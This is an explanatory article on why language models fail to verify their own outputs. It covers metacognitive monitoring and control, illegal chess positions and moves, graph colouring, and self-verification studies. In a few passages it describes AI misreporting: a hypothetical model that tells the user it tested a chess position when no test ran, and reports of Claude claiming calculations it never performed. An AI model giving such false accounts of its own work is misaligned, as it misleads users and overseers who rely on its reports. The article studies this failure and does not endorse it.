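# Why Language Models Do Not Check Whether Their Own Outputs Are Valid

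## What it means for a model to check its own output

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue any text it is given. People use these models to write prose, software, proofs and puzzles, and much of this output has to obey rules. For example, a program must compile, and each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones. A model checks its own output when it gathers evidence about whether the output obeys these rules before returning it. Models often don't do this even when they have the means to.

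Suppose someone asks a model that can run Python code for a chess exercise with White to move. The model comes up with a position in which a white rook on e1 faces the black king on e8 along an empty file. No legal game can reach that position with White to move, because Black would have had to end the previous turn with the king in check. The `status()` function in python-chess, a free Python library, detects this fault, and calling it takes about two lines of code. The model gives the user the position without running this check, and may also confidently describe a winning plan for White.

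### Tokens, tools and harnesses

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. In an explainer on text generation, Raschka traces one step from the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a selection rule picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. If that token is a comma, the software adds it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token, the text reaches a length limit, or the application applies its own stopping rule. Nothing in this basic loop tests whether the text is correct. Because the loop only adds text, a model can correct a mistake it has written only by writing more.

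A language model can steer towards a constraint that lies several words ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal activity of a Claude model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model had already activated the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Steering towards a constraint while writing is still different from testing the finished text against it.

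Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them test a draft by reasoning alone. The chess model could have gone through the pieces one by one and worked out what each attacks. Running `status()` requires a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, such as a piece of Python to execute, and other software carries out the request and returns the result as further text. The developer specifies which tools exist, but the model determines when to call them, so a model with access to Python may still not run a check. Each call also adds at least one round trip, which is a fair reason not to check everything.

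An agent is a model that works in a loop of this kind, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The software around the model is called the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, but notes that some developers use the word for everything except the model. In the simplest harness, the work ends as soon as the model returns an answer without calling another tool. A stricter harness could run `status()` itself and keep the loop running until the position passed. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together. If an agent checks its work nine times in ten, that rate is a result of both.

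### Validity and verifiers

An output is valid if it satisfies every rule that the task or domain imposes. Each rule is called a constraint, for example that each side in a chess position has exactly one king. A verifier is a program, person or model that judges whether an output is valid or correct. A verifier is sound if it never passes an output that breaks the rules it tests.

An output can pass a check and still be invalid. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes using python-chess to screen machine-generated pictures of chessboards. The library immediately catches extra kings and pawns, but no tractable algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary position can be reached by legal moves from the start of a game. Any position the library rejects is therefore invalid, but one it accepts has only passed the rules the library checks and may still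 be impossible to reach in a game.

Validity is a narrower property than truth. A bibliography can follow a journal's format exactly and still include an article that does not exist. Validity does not imply quality either, since a legal chess position may make a dull exercise. Optimality requires that no better output exists, which is much harder to test. *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed for language models that play chess, scores a move's legality separately from its strength. Checking legality requires only the rules of movement. To score strength, the testbed uses Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, and takes the average of those estimates as a baseline for the model's choice. A computer can check a position against the listed rules in a fraction of a second, but testing whether a move is the best one requires a search through possible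 continuations, which in most positions yields an estimate rather than a proof.

Validity is useful for studying whether models check their outputs because it is easy to test. A model that recommends a second-best move may have had no practical way to find the best one, but a model that outputs an impossible position had a practical way to detect the error.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call the way people keep track of their own thinking metacognition. Most research on language models borrows its version of the idea from Nelson and Narens (1990), *Metamemory*, a study of how people judge and manage their own memory. It splits cognition into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list of words, and the meta-level holds a working model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level. Control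 is the flow back down, which can start an action, continue it or end it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control brings back no information by itself, so a system also needs monitoring to control anything sensibly.

In one of their examples, students were supposed to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they recalled 49% of the items on the later test. They may have felt sure and been wrong, which would be a fault of monitoring, or they may have stopped studying before they felt sure, which would be a fault of control. The score alone doesn't show which.

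The same difficulty arises with language models. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models forced-choice questions and asked after each answer whether they would keep or withdraw it. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, right and wrong alike. Cacioli considers this consistent with monitoring without control, in which a model has information about its errors but that information doesn't affect its decision. But a model with no such information would behave the same way. Likewise, the chess model's silence doesn't show whether it had an internal signal of doubt that had no effect or no signal at all.

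Applying the scheme to a model requires only a process that produces a candidate, meaning a first complete solution, and a process that yields information about that candidate and can change what happens next. Both can run in the same network, without a separate supervising component, human-like memory, or consciousness. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) calls its use of Nelson and Narens an "operational translation", in which attempts to solve a problem stand for the object-level, and the model's self-assessments and a learned rule for acting on them stand for the meta-level. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition for models, and many papers that apply the word to any round of reflection and revision. Monitoring and control are more useful terms because an experiment can vary one and observe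 the other.

Tool-based checks do not quite fit the scheme. An error flag from `status()` gives information about the candidate, but not about the processing that produced it. Control also comes first in such a check, because the model must issue the call to get the evidence that its own monitoring lacked.

Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as an optician might study a telescope for distortions instead of trusting the view through it. Models' reports about themselves call for the same caution. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A statement such as "I double-checked this" may likewise not describe what the model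 did.

### The four steps of a check

A successful check has four steps, and a model can fail at any of them. The chess exercise includes an example of each failure.

- Deciding to check: the model sends the position without running any test.
- Detecting the error: the model writes a test that only counts the kings, finds one on each side, and passes the position.
- Acting on the result: `status()` flags the impossible check, and the model delivers the same position anyway.
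- Reporting truthfully: the model tells the user that it tested the position, and no test ever ran.

Nelson and Narens class detecting as monitoring, and deciding and acting as control. Reporting concerns what reaches the user. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, an airline agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

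Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured the first three steps in agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They count an action as a check only if the agent actively obtains outside evidence about whether the candidate meets at least one requirement of the task, for example by compiling it, running it or opening the finished file. Remarking that the work "looks correct" or declaring the task complete doesn't count. A model without tools can still check by reasoning, but it must test the output against a particular constraint rather than just remark that it looks correct.

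In one recorded run, an agent successfully checked its own output. Its task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The agent wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected it. At the faulty line, the agent needed to show that the successor of m equals the successor of m + 0, and it already had the fact that m = m + 0. It had used this fact to replace every m with m + 0, which changed both sides of the equation and left them still different in form. After reading the error message, the agent removed the successor from both sides, which left only the known fact to prove. It compiled the file again, saw the proof pass, and stopped.

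Luo and colleagues count an error as detected whenever the output of a check visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent fails to notice. So if an agent prints a wrong result and overlooks it, they record the error as detected but not repaired. Someone interested in monitoring might classify the same case as failed detection.

The steps also compound. For a candidate that starts out wrong, the chance that a check rescues it is the product of three chances:

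P(rescue) = P(check) × P(error exposed, given a check) × P(repair, given an exposed error)

If each factor were 80%, the check would fix about 51% of faulty candidates. Raising the first factor to 100% would increase the total to 64%. Beyond that, more checking would not help without better tests or better repairs.

### Lack of knowledge, hallucination and lying

Only some invalid outputs come from gaps in knowledge. A model that has never encountered a particular file format may be unable to write it or to recognise a faulty example. But the agent in the Coq run could produce the right proof step once the compiler had located the error, so its first failure didn't come from a lack of ability. Often the evidence doesn't settle the cause. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models make far more illegal moves when their own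 king is in check. They may fail to see the check, or they may see it and fail to find a legal reply.

A hallucination is a fault in the content of an output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses a common definition, text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, while *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts any wrong answer to a simple factual question. Neither definition depends on whether the output was checked or could have been. Anthropic's researchers traced one way hallucinations begin in Claude. An internal circuit declines to answer by default but switches off when a name seems familiar. This can happen even when the model knows nothing else about the person, and it then invents an answer. That fault arises while the model is forming the answer, whereas a failure to check is a failure to test the answer afterwards. Such a failure can let through a hallucination, an arithmetic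 mistake or a misplaced rook in chess.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it as true. The model that sent the impossible chess position without comment had, as far as anyone can tell, no belief that the position was impossible, so it didn't lie. A false claim to have run `status()` comes closer, but it is a lie only if the model believed it hadn't run the command. When Claude couldn't easily compute a cosine, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of one inside the model. They called this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for producing an answer without regard to whether it is true.

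## Invalid chess positions and illegal moves

Language models often receive chess positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which fits a whole position on one line:

`8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4R3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

The line has six fields. The first lists the ranks, or rows, from rank 8 on Black's side down to rank 1 on White's. Capital letters are White's pieces, lower-case letters are Black's, and digits count consecutive empty squares. The group `4k3` describes rank 5 as four empty squares, the black king on e5, and three more empty squares. The other fields give whose turn it is (`w` or `b`), which castling moves (joint moves of king and rook) each side may still make, the square that a pawn has just skipped with a two-square advance, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move. A dash means there is nothing to record in that field.

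A legal position has to meet these conditions, among others:

- Each side has exactly one king, at most eight pawns and at most sixteen pieces in all.
- No pawn stands on the first or last rank.
- The side that has just moved is not in check.
- A side with castling rights still has its king and the relevant rook on their starting squares.
- If the FEN names a skipped square, a pawn must just have passed over it.

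In the example, White has a king on e1 and a rook on e2, and Black has a king on e5. Nothing stands between the rook and the black king, so Black is in check. The position is illegal because the `w` gives White the next move. The earlier chess exercise had the same fault. Changing `w` to `b` makes the position legal, because Black can now respond to the check.

The python-chess library detects the fault:

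```python
import chess
board = chess.Board("8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4R3/4K3 w - - 0 1")
board.status()    # Status.OPPOSITE_CHECK
board.is_valid()  # False
```

`OPPOSITE_CHECK` means that the side not to move is in check. The position loads without an error because the string is well-formed FEN, so a program that never calls `status()` or `is_valid()` will treat it like any other position.

A clean result from `status()` doesn't show that a game could reach the position. Take the starting position, move White's bishop from f1 to c4, and leave everything else in place:

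`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/2B5/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQK1NR b KQkq - 0 1`

This position passes every test in the library, but it can't arise in a legal game because the bishop could not have left f1. It could only have got out through e2 or g2, and White still has pawns on both squares. Pawns can't move backwards, so those two have never moved.

### Three failures, with and without tools

A language model can produce an invalid position, as in the chess exercise with the rook on e1, accept one from a user and evaluate it as if it were real, or play an illegal move in a legal position. Avoiding each failure takes a different ability. To produce a valid position, a model has to make the pieces and the other five fields fit together. To reject an invalid one, it only has to notice one broken rule. To play a legal move, it has to know where the pieces stand and how they move, but it doesn't have to judge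 whether the position is possible.

The interpretation of a failure depends on whether the model had tools. A model without tools has to work out from text where each piece stands and what it attacks. If it plays an illegal move, it probably tracked the board badly. Any check it made in its reasoning would rely on the same tracking and could repeat the mistake, so the illegal move is poor evidence that the model didn't check.

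An experiment can show that a model fails to check its output only if it gives the model a working test, such as `status()` or a list of legal moves, and records whether the model uses it. A model that can run `status()` but delivers an impossible position without doing so has failed to check, regardless of how well it tracks the board. Most chess experiments give models no such test.

### Producing positions

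In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained four kinds of generative model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess and sampled a million positions from each. The share of legal positions ranged from 97.14% to 99.72%, so the best model produced about 2,800 illegal positions and the worst about 28,600.

These models were small, with roughly 200 million parameters, and were trained only on chess puzzles, so the rates don't carry over to a general-purpose language model asked for a chess exercise. Separate software, not the models themselves, checked the generated positions.

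Legal positions were also easier to generate than the puzzles the researchers wanted, which had a single clearly best move that strong players would find surprising. One of the four models, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), produced legal positions 99.07% of the time, but only 23.44% of its positions had a unique solution and only 0.22% met both requirements.

Feng and colleagues then trained this model further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A position scored 1 if it met both requirements, 0 if it was legal but fell short, and −2 if it was illegal. The share of positions that met both requirements rose to 2.5%.

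The researchers found that the model could raise its reward by adding pieces, such as a second queen for White or a third knight for Black. Such positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the last rank may become a queen or a knight, but they rarely resemble real games. The researchers therefore withheld the reward whenever a position had more pieces of some kind than a game starts with. A legality test in the reward can teach a model to avoid illegal positions without teaching it to run the test itself, and it does not prevent faults that the test doesn't cover.

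### Accepting impossible positions and rejecting legal ones

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether six models of late 2025 would reject impossible positions. They gave each model 500 illegal positions in FEN and asked for evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A program had built each position around one of six intended faults:

- White has a second king.
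- Black's king is missing.
- A white pawn occupies rank 1.
- Pawns fill every rank from 2 to 7.
- Two rooks, placed at random along with the kings, are meant to leave both kings in check.
- Each side has one pawn, still on its starting rank, and the skipped-square field is meant to be invalid.

All 500 positions failed python-chess's validity test.

The prompt told the models to validate the FEN before doing anything else, and it named several faults to look for, including extra kings and pawns on the end ranks. If the position was illegal, the models had to answer `null` and describe the fault. They didn't have to decide to check, and they had no tools, so the experiment measured whether they could detect a fault by reading the position.

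Rejection rates for invalid positions ranged from 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat to 96.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One position had a white pawn on g1, where a white pawn can never be. DeepSeek Chat gave White an advantage of 10,000 centipawns and a 100% chance of winning. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also returned numerical evaluations, while Gemini identified the misplaced pawn and declined to evaluate the position. The chess engine Stockfish evaluated it as 511 centipawns in White's favour. Even an engine that plays far better than any human doesn't check whether a position is legal unless someone has built in that test.

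Gemini was the only model that reasoned before it answered. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Turbo ran without reasoning, and the prompt left them little room to examine the position in writing. The reply had to begin with a curly bracket, and the required format put the evaluation before the error message. A model that followed this order had to write a number or `null` before it could write anything about legality. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an evaluation and then described a violation in the error field, which may mean that it detected the violation only after it had written the evaluation.

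The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused Gemini's lead, because the models also differ in training and a provider could filter impossible inputs before they reach the model. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0% without reasoning. A fair test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

A model can also have a high rejection rate because it tends to reject anything unfamiliar. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues can help test this. They took 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated each board 180 degrees, so a piece on a1 moved to h8. The rotated positions are still legal because only pawns are restricted to moving in one direction.

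The six models answered `null` to 1,367 of 3,000 queries about the rotated positions. In 1,324 of these answers, the model described the legal position as illegal or impossible. The most common reason, given in 818 answers, was that one side had more than one king, although every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour. For one position, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reason that "White has two kings (on d1 and e1)".

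The same positions drew only 355 `null` answers before rotation. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the usual appearance of a FEN string, which lists Black's home ranks first and White's last. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on the seventh or eighth rank, where it rarely appears in ordinary games. The models also reported problems with pieces that weren't on the board, which suggests that they misread the string before applying any rule to it.

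The table compares each model's rejections of illegal positions with its failures to evaluate legal ones. The last column combines the 500 legal positions and their 500 rotated versions. For Gemini, Kimi and Claude, that column may include some calls that failed for technical reasons.

| Model | Reasoned before answering | Illegal positions rejected | Legal positions left without an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
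| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 90.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 79.2% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | No | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 44.2% | 22.5% |

Grok declined to evaluate legal pawnless positions almost as often as illegal ones, but it left only about 11% of queries unanswered when the positions came from the openings of real games. Its `null` answers seem to have depended more on how strange a position looked than on whether it was legal. GPT-5.1 was much better at separating illegal positions from legal pawnless ones. The comparison is rough because the illegal and legal sets differ in more than legality, and the prompt also allowed `null` when a model was unsure.

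These rates are weak evidence about the fault in the worked example. The generator was meant to put both kings in check in 81 positions, but the side not to move was in check in only 25 of them. The prompt's list of faults also didn't name that fault. Of the 500 positions, 369 broke more than one rule, so a model often had several chances to find something wrong. A position with three ordinary pieces and one wrong letter is probably harder to reject than a board with two white kings.

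### Illegal moves without tools

In 2023, ChatGPT's chess was best known for its illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a genre of funny videos in which ChatGPT broke the rules. The post argues that ChatGPT could play much better with the right prompt, at around 1000 Elo, a rating based on players' results. According to a note added later, another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, consistently played legal moves at about 1800 to 2000 Elo when prompted correctly.

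Legal play doesn't prove that a model tracks the board, though. *ChessArena* cites Carlini's 2023 finding that GPT-3.5-turbo could play when given the game in the notation used for published game records, but closer analysis suggested that it relied on memorised patterns. A model that has learned from millions of such records can often continue one with a legal move because similar games continued that way. An unusual position leaves it without similar games to draw on, much as rotation did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

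By 2025, illegal moves no longer decided most games between the leading models. The data science platform Kaggle launched its Game Arena that year with a three-day exhibition tournament between language models. The Spectator called the play "woeful" but reported that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

There is less evidence on models from 2026. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play two games with high reasoning effort, giving each model the current FEN and the full list of previous moves at every turn. GPT-5.5 won one game in 39 moves and lost the other by running out of tokens. Neither game ended because of an illegal move, but two games are too few to estimate the rate of illegal moves.

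*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a chess benchmark, lists "coherence" scores of 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5 and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. The score multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal moves. Neither share can exceed 1, so a score of 0.764 means that at most 23.6% of the games included an illegal move. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary, according to the accompanying blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), so these second-hand figures are weak evidence about how often recent models break the rules.

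Scores on chess puzzles don't measure how often models make illegal moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives a model a FEN string and asks for the single best move. The October 2026 version allows up to a million tokens of output, but the model's only tool is for submitting its answer. The grading program compares the answer with one correct move, so an illegal move and a legal but inferior move both count as wrong. The puzzles are also hard for people. Of five experienced players who each tried about 20, the best two solved 75%. A low score could therefore come entirely from legal but inferior moves.

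### Illegal moves with a list of legal moves

A model given a list of legal moves does not have to work out which moves the rules allow. It only has to confirm that its chosen move is in the list, so a lack of chess knowledge does not explain an illegal move.

*ChessArena* put this list in the prompt for most of its models because they couldn't play effectively without it. Several still played illegal moves, in some cases at rates above 5%. Some lost to an opponent that picked legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move in the required format.

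Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain every such failure. In a separate test with 200 questions, *ChessArena* named a square and asked models to identify the piece on it and list that piece's legal moves. For some questions the right answer was no moves, because the square was empty or held a piece whose side was not to move. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 answered almost perfectly, so they could work out a single piece's legal moves when asked directly. In a game, a model must also choose among all its pieces and submit its choice correctly.

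*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models check their moves, by making the list of legal moves available on request. At each turn, a model could request the current board, request this list, or make a move. It received no history from earlier turns. If it submitted an illegal move, the harness rejected the move, returned an error message with the position in FEN, and let the model try again. The model lost the game if it made three invalid replies at one step or went through ten exchanges without making a move.

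The project began as a leaderboard in 2024. When Saplin first played models against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, none won a game. The 2025 study ran the same kind of match, with 30 games per model. Models that their developers describe as reasoning or thinking models lost, on average, 24.4% of their games by breaking the instructions, compared with 71.9% for the others. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won every game.

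These averages cover 44 models and exclude another 35 that never completed a game. Those 35 lost every game by breaking the instructions, so the rates across all the models Kolasani and colleagues tested were higher. But the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* reports that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 mastered the instructions, so the averages shouldn't be taken to represent the best models, even of that year.

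Failing to follow instructions is also different from attempting an illegal move. In an analysis of 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted 122.70 replies per 1,000 moves that contained no recognisable action, and 74.86 attempts at an illegal move, or about one for every 13 moves. They didn't report either rate separately for reasoning models and other models.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could propose good moves, but they often failed to submit them in a form that the harness accepted. By themselves, DeepSeek-R1 completed only 62.4% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 73.6%. Every game reached a natural end when a model from the GPT-4.1 family combined either model's proposals with those of other models and wrote the final reply.

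Kolasani and colleagues also varied how two reasoning models received the board and the list. The scores below come from 30 games per variation against the random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. Both models used their low reasoning setting.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: board as a diagram, list of legal moves, both on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
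| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in FEN, legal moves on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Trouble reading the board diagram could explain much of the difference in o4-mini's scores. Its score rose by nearly 22 percentage points when the board came in FEN and the list stayed optional. It also rose by 20 points when the prompt included the list without a request. That second gain could suggest that the model had often neglected to ask for the list, but in the study's larger set of 74 standard games, o4-mini never lost by breaking the instructions, and its weaker results came from draws.

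Removing the list altogether hurt Grok 3 Mini badly but o4-mini only slightly. The o4-mini drop, from 95.0% to 86.7%, equals two and a half games out of 30 and could easily be chance. Grok's larger drop suggests that it depended on the list to find playable moves. Neither result measures how often a model compared its chosen move with the list before submitting it.

The illegal attempts are better evidence. Kolasani and colleagues found that models sometimes requested the list of legal moves, received it, and then chose a move that wasn't on it. Poor board tracking can't explain these errors, because the models had the legal moves available. A model that plays an illegal move without ever requesting the list has failed earlier, by not checking. The published rate of 74.86 per 1,000 moves combines both cases. Separating them would require a record, for each illegal attempt, of whether the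 model had already seen the legal moves for that position.

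## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Looking a move up in a list is much less work than choosing a good one, which makes the illegal moves surprising. People often expect language models to catch their own errors for the same reason. The full argument has three parts:

1. For many problems, verifying a solution takes less work than finding one.
2. A model that can attempt a problem can also carry out the verification.
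3. A model can therefore improve its answers by checking them.

The first premise comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The second is a claim about language models and needs its own evidence. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a checker that often rejects correct answers can do more harm than good.

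### A graph-colouring example

Solving a graph-colouring problem means giving each point (vertex) of a network a colour so that no two vertices joined by a connection (edge) have the same colour. For example, a graph might have five vertices, A to E, and six edges: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and AC. With three colours, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to colour it, and only 18 obey the rule.

Checking a proposed colouring takes at most six comparisons, one for each edge. If A is red, B green, C blue, D red and E green, the two ends of every edge have different colours, so the colouring is valid. If E were red instead, the check would fail at DE and EA.

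The difference grows quickly with size. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates new reasoning problems, uses graphs with up to 28 vertices. There are about 23 trillion ways to assign three colours to 28 vertices, but a graph of that size has at most 378 edges, so checking one assignment takes at most 378 comparisons. A good solving program skips most of those assignments, but no known method is fast on every graph.

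*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to written reasoning. It treats each intermediate conclusion as a point and each valid inference as an arrow between points. A model has to find a path of arrows from the question to the answer to produce a solution, but only has to test the arrows on a given path to check one.

### Problems where checking is not easier

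The six comparisons show that a colouring is valid, but not that it uses as few colours as possible. To check that, the verifier in *BeyondBench* also needs the smallest number of colours that works for the graph. That number is easy to find in the five-vertex example, because A, B and C are all connected to one another and so need three colours. A larger graph may need many colours without such an obvious proof that it does.

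The same difficulty arises when the right answer is that no solution exists. *MathConstraint* (2026) contains 39 types of combinatorial problem in which a model must either give a solution that satisfies every constraint or report that there is none. Anyone can test a solution against the constraints, but a bare "none" includes nothing to test. The benchmark relies on specialised solving programs to establish which problems have no solution.

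Written reasoning often leaves steps out. If a proof jumps to a distant conclusion, the checker has to find the missing steps, which is the work that checking was supposed to avoid. An error can also stay hidden for several steps. Suppose a solver misreads "five fewer than Ann" as "five fewer than Ben" and much later arrives at a negative number of apples. Every step in between may follow from the one before. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two tests of a step, whether it follows from what came before and whether it supports what comes next. They prove that no rule based only on the first test can always find where the reasoning first breaks down.

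Checking a fact may take the same knowledge as recalling it. Someone who has no idea when a treaty was signed can't tell whether a proposed year is right. Researchers call the advantage of checking over producing the generation-verification gap, and they disagree about whether models have one for facts. Earlier work reported no gap when Qwen-2 answered factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) attributes that result to how well the model's training covered those facts, and argues that the gap does exist for factual questions.

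Finally, some work has no single standard of correctness. A program can confirm that a poem has fourteen lines, for example, but not that it is moving. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people judge the same answer differently, no verifier that always gives that answer the same verdict can be perfectly accurate.

### Early tests with GPT-4

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the second premise on problems that a short program can check. They used GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, on three kinds of problem:

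- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 1, 1, 4 and 6, the product works, but the sum is only 12.
- Graph colouring, on small graphs.
- STRIPS planning: find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, where each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. In Blocksworld the actions move blocks between stacks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated names for the actions and facts, such as "succumb".

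GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it used its own criticism in the next attempt, continuing until it approved a solution or reached 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4 as the checker. For graph colouring, the verifier was a single Python loop that compared the colours at the two ends of every edge.

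The accuracies below come from 100 problems of each kind. The last two columns come from separate, larger sets of GPT-4's verdicts.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier says only right or wrong | Sound verifier, 15 fresh tries | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
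| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Checking its own work made GPT-4 worse at every task tested except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, it accepted only 5 of 118 correct solutions (about 4%) and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. Its criticisms often referred to edges that weren't in the graph.

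A check that takes a program little computation can still be unreliable when a model does it from text. If a model gets each comparison right 98% of the time, it has a 55% chance of making 30 comparisons without an error. GPT-4 also rejected 15.5% of correct plans in one version of Blocksworld and 97.1% in the other, although following a plan step by step takes the same amount of work in both. Stechly and colleagues argue that computational complexity should matter little to a model that works mainly by "approximate retrieval", or recalling patterns like those it has seen. The effect of changing the names between the two versions fits that explanation.

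With a sound verifier, GPT-4 did about as well when it was given the same prompt again as when it was told that its last answer was wrong. More detailed feedback also made little difference, except in Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty action raised accuracy to 87%. Most of the gain therefore came from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick out a correct one. Even so, 15 tries solved only 40% of the graphs. They would have solved 93% if GPT-4 had had an independent 16% chance on every try at every graph, so it must have kept failing on some of them.

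*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that review without outside feedback lowered models' accuracy. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

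Earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. But this method prevents the model from changing a correct answer and gives it another guess whenever it is wrong. Without the correct answers, the size of the drop in score depended on the wording of the request. When GPT-4 Turbo was given a neutral request to verify its answer, its score on the maths problems fell by only half a percentage point in the first round, or one question out of 200.

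In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues studied finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step.

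Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. When Tyen and colleagues gave a model the location of the mistake and had it continue from there, it corrected many wrong answers and made few correct ones wrong. They concluded that models correct themselves poorly mainly because they fail to find their errors.

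### Later models as checkers

Few of these early models reasoned at length before they answered, and all are now years out of date. Newer models check answers much better, but a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in someone's solution to it.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in a flawed solution. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 39.3% of solutions to harder ones. Giving it a correct reference solution raised these figures only to 63.6% and 43.7%. The model didn't need to solve the problem when it had the reference, so inability to solve it can't explain the remaining failures.

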